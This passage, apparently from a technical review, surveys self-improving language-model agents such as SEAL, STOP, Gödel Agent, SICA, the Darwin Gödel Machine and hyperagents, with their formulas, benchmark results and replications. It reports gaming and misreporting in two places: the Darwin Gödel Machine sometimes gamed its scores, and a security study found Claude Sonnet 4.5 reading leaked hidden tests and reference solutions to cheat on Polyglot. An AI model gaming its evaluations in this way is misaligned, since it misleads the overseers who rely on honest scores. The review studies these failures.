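A language model can also make lasting changes to its weights by choosing what to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes about it. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The system then trains the original model to write more notes like those that led to the best answers.

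A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passages. Training on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes to the training material raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it scored with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds brought smaller gains.

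SEAL can also choose training settings. On a set of visual puzzles, a smaller model picked its own learning rate, number of training passes and ways of varying the examples. The share of its attempts that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5% after it learned to make these choices. Settings that people had designed solved all the puzzles, but the test had only eight, and the researchers had picked puzzles that a small model could solve with good settings.

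SEAL's training step is fixed as gradient descent on a small set of extra weights. People also designed the scoring and the procedure that teaches the model to write notes. The model therefore has much less direct control over its weights than Irie's matrix does, although SEAL's changes can last. They can also do damage, as the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined when it learned one passage after another.

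In SEAL, people write the instruction for making the notes, such as "list the implications" or "rewrite the passage". In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote its own instructions and chose some training settings. In one variant, it also saw the best and worst instructions from earlier rounds.

The variant with this record beat the "implications" instruction but peaked at 45.1%, below the 50.3% from the "rewrite" instruction. These figures aren't comparable with SEAL's because they come from a newer model and a different set-up. In both variants, the instructions soon became very similar. The record helped for a while, but it could also speed up this loss of variety, and Cheong and colleagues suggest explicitly rewarding novelty. Their model still had to learn every set of notes by predicting the next token, so it couldn't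 try a different update rule, such as one that causes less forgetting.

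## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

When SEAL trained on new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. An agent can avoid that kind of damage by keeping its foundation model frozen and editing only its scaffold, the code and prompts around the model. A set of tests on the new version replaces a proof that the edit helps, and the results help determine which version makes the next edit.

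### Running an improver on its own source

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short Python program that improves other programs. This seed improver takes a program and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best one. Since the seed improver is also a program, it can take its own source as input. It then needs a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

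û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks.

Here s is a starting program for a task, u scores programs for that task, and L is the language model. I(u, s, L) is the program that the improver I returns, so an improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

This tests an improver more directly than Gödel Agent's task score does, but it still measures how well the improver works on other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver with a higher score isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

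The main test task used strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 often rewrote the improver to use a known search method, such as keeping the best few candidates and developing each further.

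The gains carried over to some other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver from the fourth round, unchanged, on five new problems. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed improver. On assigning facilities to locations, it scored 22.1%, compared with 20.6% for the seed improver.

With weaker models, the same loop made the improver worse. The average score with GPT-3.5 fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at improving the improver, even though it had scored higher with the seed improver. It started at 65%, ahead of GPT-4, because GPT-4 tended to write complicated programs that ran out of time.

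Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing random pieces of text with a small chance of a change on each line, did little harm to a short program but ruined the longer improver. In other runs, most of the new improvers were so bad that one that accidentally returned its input unchanged won, which ended all progress. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, performance declined more slowly, partly because most of its edits were small and harmless. Running an improver on itself therefore doesn't guarantee progress, which also depends on how good the frozen model's suggestions are.

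### Patching a program while it runs

STOP writes a new improver in each round. Gödel Agent edits its code in the computer's memory while the code is running. Python allows a program to replace its own functions in this way, which programmers call monkey patching. Yin and colleagues gave the agent four basic actions:

- read its current code
- test its current way of doing the task
- replace any part of its code
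- call its improvement function again.

The last action makes it possible to change the improvement function itself. A Python function that is already running continues with its old instructions, but the next call uses the new ones.

Yin and colleagues tested Gödel Agent on reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge and science. The agent started with a prompt telling the model to reason step by step. On a set of multilingual mathematics problems, that prompt alone scored 28.0% with GPT-3.5, and the agent's final version scored 64.2%. Meta Agent Search, which uses a fixed improver, scored 53.4%. On the other three benchmarks, Gödel Agent led Meta Agent Search by 1.5 points or less.

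A version with no restrictions reached 90.6% on the mathematics problems, mainly because it began calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. That is an improvement for a user who only wants correct answers, but it provides little evidence of how well the agent can redesign its scaffold.

A better example is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its use of the language model, the agent replaced that part of its code with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. An agent that could edit only its prompts could not have made this change.

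Self-editing was also risky. In 100 trials on the mathematics problems, performance dropped temporarily in 92 and ended below the starting level in 14. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code. The merged mail program carried the same risk. Gödel Agent recovers from many mistakes because a failed action ends the current sequence and passes the error message to the next step. Without this error handling, its mathematics score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

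### Letting the best agent make the next edit

STOP and Gödel Agent weren't general-purpose coding agents. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built one that can work on any software project, including its own. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, starts with tools for opening files, overwriting them and running commands. It also has helper agents for particular jobs. Each iteration has three steps:

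1. The newest agent takes a set of benchmark tests, and the results go into an archive.
2. The best agent in the archive becomes the improver.
3. The improver studies the earlier versions and their results, chooses one change and writes it into the code. This produces the next agent.

"Best" depends on speed and cost as well as correct answers:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 · (1 − time / 300 seconds).

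The formula caps cost at $10 and time at 300 seconds per problem, and it halves the result if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solved every problem for $10 each, just inside the time limit, would score about 0.5, the same as an agent that immediately gave up on every problem at no cost.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent has to fix real problems in open-source Python projects and hidden tests check whether the fixes work. On 50 of these tasks, SICA rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. Its progress was uneven, with scores of 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

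At first, SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote tools for editing parts of files. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower costs, and that their five-minute limit may have lowered the starting scores.

SICA improved little on difficult mathematics and science questions. One of its helper agents used o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, and in many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. On its own, o3-mini already scored 87% on the mathematics questions and 79% on the science questions, which left the scaffold little to add. SICA's first version averaged 76% across both. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

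SICA also had trouble generating new, workable changes. Its first ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor early idea, such as storing open files in memory, could lower the quality of the whole run.

### Keeping weaker versions as possible parents

An agent that always builds on its best version can miss a change that hurts at first but makes a later improvement possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore allow almost any earlier version to become a parent. Their system, the DGM, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests and adds a growing population of agents. It works like this:

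1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's record of a failed task and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

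These test numbers apply to SWE-bench. The rule for picking parents gives each agent the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight. For example, suppose an archive has three agents:

- Agent A scores 50% and has four working children, so its weight is 0.100.
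- Agent B scores 40% and has no children, so its weight is 0.269.
- Agent C scores 20% and has no children, so its weight is 0.047.

The rule picks B about 65% of the time, A 24% and C 11%. A has the best score, but the system has already explored it several times. C has a poor score, but the rule still picks it occasionally. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible.

The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

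The DGM gave itself tools for viewing and replacing parts of files. It also learned to make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best, and to consider its earlier attempts before making new ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that discarded every agent that scored lower than its parent would have lost this line.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The Polyglot figures below come from a 50-task subset, so they differ from the full result.

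| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improved its SWE-bench score by 19 points even when the first agent made every edit, so that the improver itself never changed. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 points. Allowing weaker agents to become parents made about as much difference, and the DGM cannot edit that rule. Without an archive of earlier agents, a single bad edit made all later progress harder.

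The improved agents also seem to have edited code more reliably. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

The runs with a fixed improver or no archive cost less than the full run, at about $10,000 each. The fixed improver's progress had already slowed, so more money might not have closed the gap, but nobody tested this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the full experiment only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

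The new scaffold sometimes helped other models a great deal. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run added only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, also reports that the system sometimes gamed its scores, which a later section covers.

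### Why coding is a special case

The mail program could become excellent at sorting letters without getting any better at editing software. Gödel Agent had a similar problem, because a higher score in mathematics wasn't evidence that it could write better code. A coding agent's own scaffold is another software project, so the tool the DGM uses to replace a few lines in someone else's program also works on its own code.

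Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat a higher coding score as evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself. If that is true, selecting agents with higher coding scores also selects for the ability to self-improve, without a separate test of that ability. Robeyns and colleagues made a similar point. An agent is itself a piece of software, so they thought full self-improvement would probably appear in coding agents before other kinds.

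But the two skills only partly overlap. A benchmark task specifies what is wrong, while a self-improving agent also has to work out which of its own features to change, which SICA struggled to do. In the DGM, o1 makes that choice using a fixed prompt, so the agent's coding score mainly measures how well it can carry out o1's suggestion. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues identify this fixed step as a limitation and extend the DGM with an editable improver, which the next section covers.

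The connection is even weaker in the DGM's Polyglot experiment, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent's code while o3-mini attempted the exercises. A scaffold that helps o3-mini solve exercises might not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite an agent.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested whether agents with higher scores produce better descendants. For each agent in a finished search, it compared the measure the system had used to choose parents with the best average score among that agent's descendants. For SICA's measure, the correlation was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. For the DGM's, it was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. Even the highest correlation, 0.44, accounts for only about 20% of the variation in descendants' scores.

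Poor measurement may explain part of this result. An agent that has taken only a few tests has an unreliable score, which can't predict much. These systems select agents using such scores, so they can easily choose the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, estimates an agent's potential as

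tests passed in its clade / tests taken in its clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its descendants pass 25 of 40. A has the better score, 60% against 40%. HGM would usually select B, because B's clade has passed 55% of its tests and A's only 33%.

HGM picks agents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent, usually close to its clade's success rate, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more when a clade has taken few tests, so an agent from a new clade can be picked even when another clade has a higher success rate.

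HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM gives every working child a full batch of tests, even if it fails the first nine. HGM tests one agent on one task at a time, and makes a new agent only when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

HGM's measure correlated at 0.78 with descendants' scores on SWE-bench and at 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues removed the most closely related test results from each estimate so that no estimate would partly predict itself. Pooling a whole clade's tests also gives a larger sample, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

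In a direct comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM, the DGM and SICA all started with the same agent, which scored 40%. HGM raised the score to 56.7%, the DGM to 53.3% and SICA to 50.0%. HGM's lead over the DGM is only two tasks, which is weak evidence that it finds better agents. Its saving in computing time is clearer, since it used 517 CPU-hours for 800 tests while the DGM used 1,231. SICA failed after 360 tests because its prompts had become too long for the model.

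A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, which was then the best leaderboard result for an agent using that model. On tasks from a related benchmark that it hadn't seen during the search, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent with access to the true long-term value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, which removes one of the main obstacles to building a Gödel machine. It also assumes that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent's score matters. HGM has to estimate future potential from past results, so it lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee.

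### Results from 2026

Newer systems have passed these scores. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a score of 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. It scored 70.6% without them. Better models explain much of the rise since 2025. HGM's first agent scored 53.2% with GPT-5 mini before it had edited anything, more than the DGM's best agent scored after 80 iterations. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

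Recent work has also changed the information an agent uses to edit itself. The DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its work on several tasks to find a recurring fault, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another line. In the second case, it tries to work out what the other agent did differently, without copying that agent's code.

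Suppose a task depends on four parts of an agent's scaffold, and one of them is broken. After one failure, any of the four could be the cause. If the agent also fails a task that uses only two of them, and for the same reason, the broken part must be one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures in this way raises the chance of a successful repair, but they assume that the evidence is sound. If the two failures have different causes, the comparison could lead the agent to the wrong part.

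Their scores were much higher than the DGM's. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which leaves little room for Polyglot to measure further progress.

The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that also uses HGM's selection rule, choosing agents by their descendants' results, while keeping its evaluator frozen. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the fact that an agent's code can be inspected before the agent runs any tests. Inspection can give information about how a change works, but it can't establish that the new agent is more capable.

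### What each system can edit

The main systems in this family all let an agent edit its own code but not the model's weights or the scoring rule. They differ in how much code the agent can change and in how they choose which agent makes the next edit.

| System | What it can edit | What else stays fixed | Which version edits next |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The tasks and the number of rounds | The latest improver |
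| Gödel Agent | Its running code, including its improvement function | The goal | The version now running |
| SICA | Its full codebase, including tools, prompts and helper agents | The outer loop and the selection rule | The agent with the highest utility so far |
| DGM | Its codebase, including tools, prompts and workflow | The o1 diagnosis step, the archive and the selection rule | Usually a high scorer with few working children |
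| HGM | Its codebase, including tools, prompts and workflow | The search and selection rules | Usually an agent whose clade passes many tests |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its codebase | The search rules and the kinds of comparison | Usually an agent from a successful clade, or a failing agent that it can compare with another line |

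## Hyperagents: making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses a fixed prompt, written for coding, to decide what each rewrite should change. Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that could also improve itself on tasks where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing its own program.

Their alternative is the hyperagent, a single program that contains a task agent and an improver. The improver can edit the whole program, including its own code, much like the merged mail program. Zhang and colleagues published the idea in March 2026 and revised the paper in November. They added hyperagents to the DGM and called the result DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H).

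### One program and a one-line instruction

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Its task agent sends the task to a language model in a single call and returns the reply. Its improver receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations, the number of iterations left and the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location. The improver has to work out for itself what is wrong and what to change.

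The main loop works like this:

```
archive = [first agent and its score]
repeat for each iteration:
    choose parents from the archive
    for each parent:
        child = the parent's improver edits a copy of the parent
        score the child on the tasks
        if the child still runs:
            add the child and its score to the archive
```

Each parent's own improver makes the edits, so a change to the improver has no effect until the changed version becomes a parent. A child that scores worse than its parent still joins the archive, as in the DGM.

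The rule for choosing parents is the DGM's with one change. The fixed midpoint of 0.5 becomes m, the average score of the three best agents in the archive:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) · 1 / (1 + n).

As before, α is the agent's score and n is the number of its children that still run. Suppose the archive has three agents, so that m is 0.70:

- Agent A scores 0.80 and has three children, so its weight is 0.731 × 1/4 = 0.183.
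- Agent B scores 0.70 and has no children, so its weight is 0.500.
- Agent C scores 0.60 and has one child, so its weight is 0.269 × 1/2 = 0.134.

The rule picks B about 61% of the time, A 22% and C 16%.

A midpoint of 0.5 hardly separates agents once they all score well. In this example, before the adjustment for children, it would make A's score count only 1.3 times as much as C's. With m at 0.70, A's score counts 2.7 times as much.

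### What a hyperagent can edit

Within a time limit for each iteration, a hyperagent can change these parts of both its task agent and its improver:

- prompts and the code that reads the model's replies
- tools, memory and logs
- error handling and the order in which steps run
- the number and arrangement of calls to the language model.

A hyperagent can't change the language model itself, the tasks, the evaluator or the total number of iterations. It also can't change the rule for choosing parents, except in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. By their definition, the system is not fully self-referential.

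### Coding, paper review and robot rewards

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median with a 95% interval, which they calculated by resampling the runs. With only five runs, this kind of interval stretches from the worst run to the best.

On the Polyglot programming exercises, 80 iterations of DGM-H raised the score on 50 training tasks from 14.0% to 34.0% (30.0–38.0%) and the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1–28.0%). The original DGM had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, respectively. DGM-H did nearly as well without a prompt designed for coding, but its editable improver gave it no advantage on coding tasks.

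The other main experiment covered two tasks in the same run of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The score is the fraction of correct predictions.

In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's movements. A simulator uses the formula to train a four-legged robot. During the search, the agent writes rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it has to write one that gets the robot's body as high as possible. Rewarding height alone teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348, but jumping can score more.

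| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H, first improver makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
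| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its replies weren't in the format that the scoring program expected, so the score doesn't show that the language model can't judge papers. Part of the later gain came from learning the format, and that part may be large. One agent in these experiments accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would probably score about 0.5.

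On paper review, the best of the five fixed-improver runs scored only 0.130, so the first improver, left unedited, barely solved the format problem in 100 iterations. The comparison with a fixed improver therefore shows that editing can fix a very weak improver, but it is weaker evidence on whether editing helps a good one.

The hand-customised DGM is a harder test because people had rewritten its fixed prompt for the new tasks. DGM-H had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. However, DGM-H's rewards nearly always made the robot jump, while the customised DGM's often left it standing tall. An improver that started with one line of instructions thus did about as well as one that people had adapted to the tasks, and perhaps slightly better.

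Zhang and colleagues report that DGM-H did significantly better (p < 0.05) than the original DGM, the fixed-improver version and the version without an archive. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, the exact two-sided form of this test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so if they paired individual runs, they must have used a one-sided or approximate form. The differences in the medians are large, but five runs is a small sample.

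### Measuring the improver separately

A high task score doesn't show whether the improver got better or the task agent just received some useful edits. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze an improver, let it generate up to k new task agents from a given starting agent, and calculate

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent.

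The best new agent is chosen using a separate set of validation tasks. If an improver starts with an agent that scores 0.10 and its best agent after 50 attempts scores 0.45, its imp@50 is 0.35. The measure counts gains of the same size equally, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1.

The test task, which the earlier runs hadn't included, was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution and the marking guidelines, then grades the solution as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. Its score is the fraction of its grades that match those of human experts.

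Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. They didn't simply pick the one with the highest score. Instead, they looked at how much each agent's descendants improved on it, and multiplied each gain by 0.6 for every generation between them. For example, suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.50, and a grandchild scores 0.70. Its growth score is

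(0.10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.044.

This favours agents that lead to better versions quickly, which is a more direct sign of a good improver than a high task score.

They then transferred the whole hyperagent, its task agent alone, or its improver alone. To isolate one half, they took the code changes that had produced the hyperagent and left out those that affected the other half. Every version initially scored about zero on mathematics grading.

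| What they transferred | imp@50 |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. In a similar test, agents from the hand-customised DGM had an imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0–0.010), so what had helped them on the paper and robot tasks didn't carry over.

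This is good evidence that DGM-H made its improver better in a way that wasn't specific to the original tasks. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the first agent again scored zero for giving replies in the wrong format. An improver that had already learned to check for this would have a large head start. But fixing the format can't explain the whole gain. According to an estimate in the best grader's instructions, the most common grades each apply to about 35% of solutions, so always giving one of them would score only about 0.35.

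### Tools the improver wrote for itself

The improvers developed several tools without being asked, including a performance tracker and a memory file for conclusions and plans. The tracker saves each version's score and compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before.

In one run, the improver used its memory to compare earlier versions and plan its next edit. Version 55 was right about 63% of papers but rejected too many good ones. Version 64 was more balanced and was right about 61%. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver noted that an earlier edit had overcorrected, and planned to combine version 55's critical approach with version 64's balance. It then wrote explicit criteria for rejecting a paper. It had also noted that telling the model to follow a set procedure worked better than telling it to adopt an attitude,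 such as being "rigorous".

Some improvers also wrote code to detect when a task agent almost always gave the same answer. One such agent accepted 99% of papers, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the improver found and corrected the problem.

Another tool changed the improver's instructions based on how many iterations were left. It recommended major changes when more than five remained, and only cautious fixes when two or fewer did. This planning is less sophisticated than it sounds, because in a run of 100 iterations the advice would change only near the end.

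Most of these tools would be useful for almost any task, which fits the transfer result. But Zhang and colleagues identified them by reading the code and didn't remove them one at a time to see which ones mattered.

### Whether the gains build on each other

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an improver that works well on a new task also keeps getting better there. They ran DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 iterations and let the improver continue to edit itself. DGM-H scored 0.640 (0.550–0.720) when it started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) when it started from the simple first agent. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

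The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with a frozen improver. Making the improver editable and running four times as many iterations added only about 0.01. The transferred improver gave the system a faster start, but there is little sign that later edits to it brought further gains. Part of the reason may be that the task leaves less room for improvement at this level. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, scored 0.670.

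In another test, DGM-H started with ProofAutoGrader as its task agent and a transferred improver. Over 200 iterations, the score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full set of problems, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new grader recognised more solutions that were partly or almost correct, though it was slightly worse at recognising fully correct ones. The average size of its errors fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

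Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible, and that new tasks could help the system keep improving. But the fixed language model could also be the limit, as it seems to have been in some earlier systems.

The experiments also compared methods over the same number of iterations, not the same amount of computation. An evolved improver could make more calls to the language model in each iteration, so some of DGM-H's lead over the fixed improver might come from doing more work per iteration. For DGM-H, 100 iterations on papers and robots used an estimated 84 million tokens, 33 million for editing and the rest for evaluation.

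Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They describe such improvement as a long-term motivation for the work.

### Letting hyperagents choose the parents

In another experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule started as random selection, and the most recent agent in the archive ran its own version. Zhang and colleagues compared this setup with a rule that stayed random and with their usual hand-made rule. The scores below are averages across paper review and robot reward design.

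| Rule for choosing parents | Test score |
|---|---:|
| Always random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Starts random, hyperagents can edit it | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Hand-made rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In every run, the hyperagents soon replaced the random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that gives a bonus to options that the system has tried less often. A typical version was

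score + c · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number from this agent, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c at 0.1 and 100 children in total, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 0.21, and one with nine children gets 0.07.

Later versions added bonuses for variety and for recent agents, and some explored more when progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues think these rules became too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. The set-up may also have contributed, because the last agent to join the archive controlled the next choice, even if that agent was poor.

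### Outside tests of the system

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security study that used the released code, found a flaw in the Polyglot set-up. Each exercise's folder included a version history that still contained the hidden tests and the reference solution. In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them and used them to cheat. The original DGM had the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. Their Polyglot experiments used older models, which may not have exploited the flaw.

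The same study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all of its hyperagent experiments because the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced only empty or broken edits. As with STOP, an editable improver helps little if the underlying model can't make the first few useful edits.

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the DGM-H results in *MetaShare*. They built their own version of DGM-H and ran it five times on Polyglot, where its median score was 28%, close to the original 26.7%. The replication wasn't exact, because they used a newer model for the improver and rejected edits that failed some basic checks. For paper review and robot reward design, they relied on the published figures.

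Their main criticism is that DGM-H wastes what it learns from failed edits. An agent may record a failure in its memory, but only its descendants inherit the note, so other lines can repeat the mistake. MetaShare, their extension of DGM-H, writes a short description of every edit with the change in score. It then shows each improver some of the best and worst edits from elsewhere in the archive. Every ten iterations, a separate model suggests kinds of edit that the system has neglected.

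MetaShare's median scores were 0.79 on paper review and 0.40 on robot reward design, compared with 0.71 and 0.37 for DGM-H, and it found its best agent in fewer iterations. MetaShare generates three possible edits at a time, which could explain part of the gain, so Bhutani and colleagues tested a version that did this without the shared records or suggestions. On the validation papers, that version scored 0.72 and the full system scored 0.83. The records therefore seem to help, although many of the intervals in the wider comparison overlap.

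People designed MetaShare's record-keeping, and the agents can't edit it. This supports the earlier point that a good fixed mechanism can work better than one the system has to invent. Bhutani and colleagues suggest that some useful structures may not emerge without help, and leave it to future work to let hyperagents develop such mechanisms themselves.

### Other systems with editable improvers

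Several other systems from 2026 let an agent edit only selected parts of its improver. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows written instructions called skills. Its improver has five roles: diagnosing a failure, looking up related cases, deciding how many edits to try, proposing an edit and carrying it out. Each role has its own instruction file.

A fast loop uses five roles to edit the agent's skills after a failure. After every second round, a slow loop treats the improver's recent record as another failure and has the same five roles rewrite their own instructions. The set of roles and their order stay fixed.

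With the same language model throughout, MetaSkill-Evolve scored higher than a version with a fixed improver on all three test sets:

| Test | Fixed improver | Editable improver | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OfficeQA, questions about documents | 48.94% | 55.32% | 6.38 |
| SealQA, questions that need a search | 37.21% | 45.26% | 8.05 |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 92.31% | 94.23% | 1.92 |

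These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The fixed version also made only one edit per round and couldn't use ideas from other branches, so the two systems differed in more than their improvers. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 52 episodes. If that was the test size, the gain is one extra success.

The OfficeQA result also seems unstable. The main experiment ran for five rounds, with two updates to the improver. In another with six rounds and three updates, the full system scored 48.94%, the same as the fixed version. Either the extra round lowered the score or scores vary by several points from run to run.

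*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* arranges its agent in three layers. The bottom layer plays text-based games, the middle layer rewrites the bottom layer, and the top layer rewrites the middle layer's strategy. The code that runs the top layer stays fixed. Scores rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, and by 15.0 on the harder MiniHack. They did not improve on the full game of NetHack, which was beyond the language model's ability. The gains are measured against the starting scaffold, so they don't show how much the editable strategy added.

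The paper also cites other researchers' work in which automatic changes to a scaffold sometimes did no better than giving the original agent more attempts at each task. Zhang and colleagues didn't include that comparison for hyperagents.

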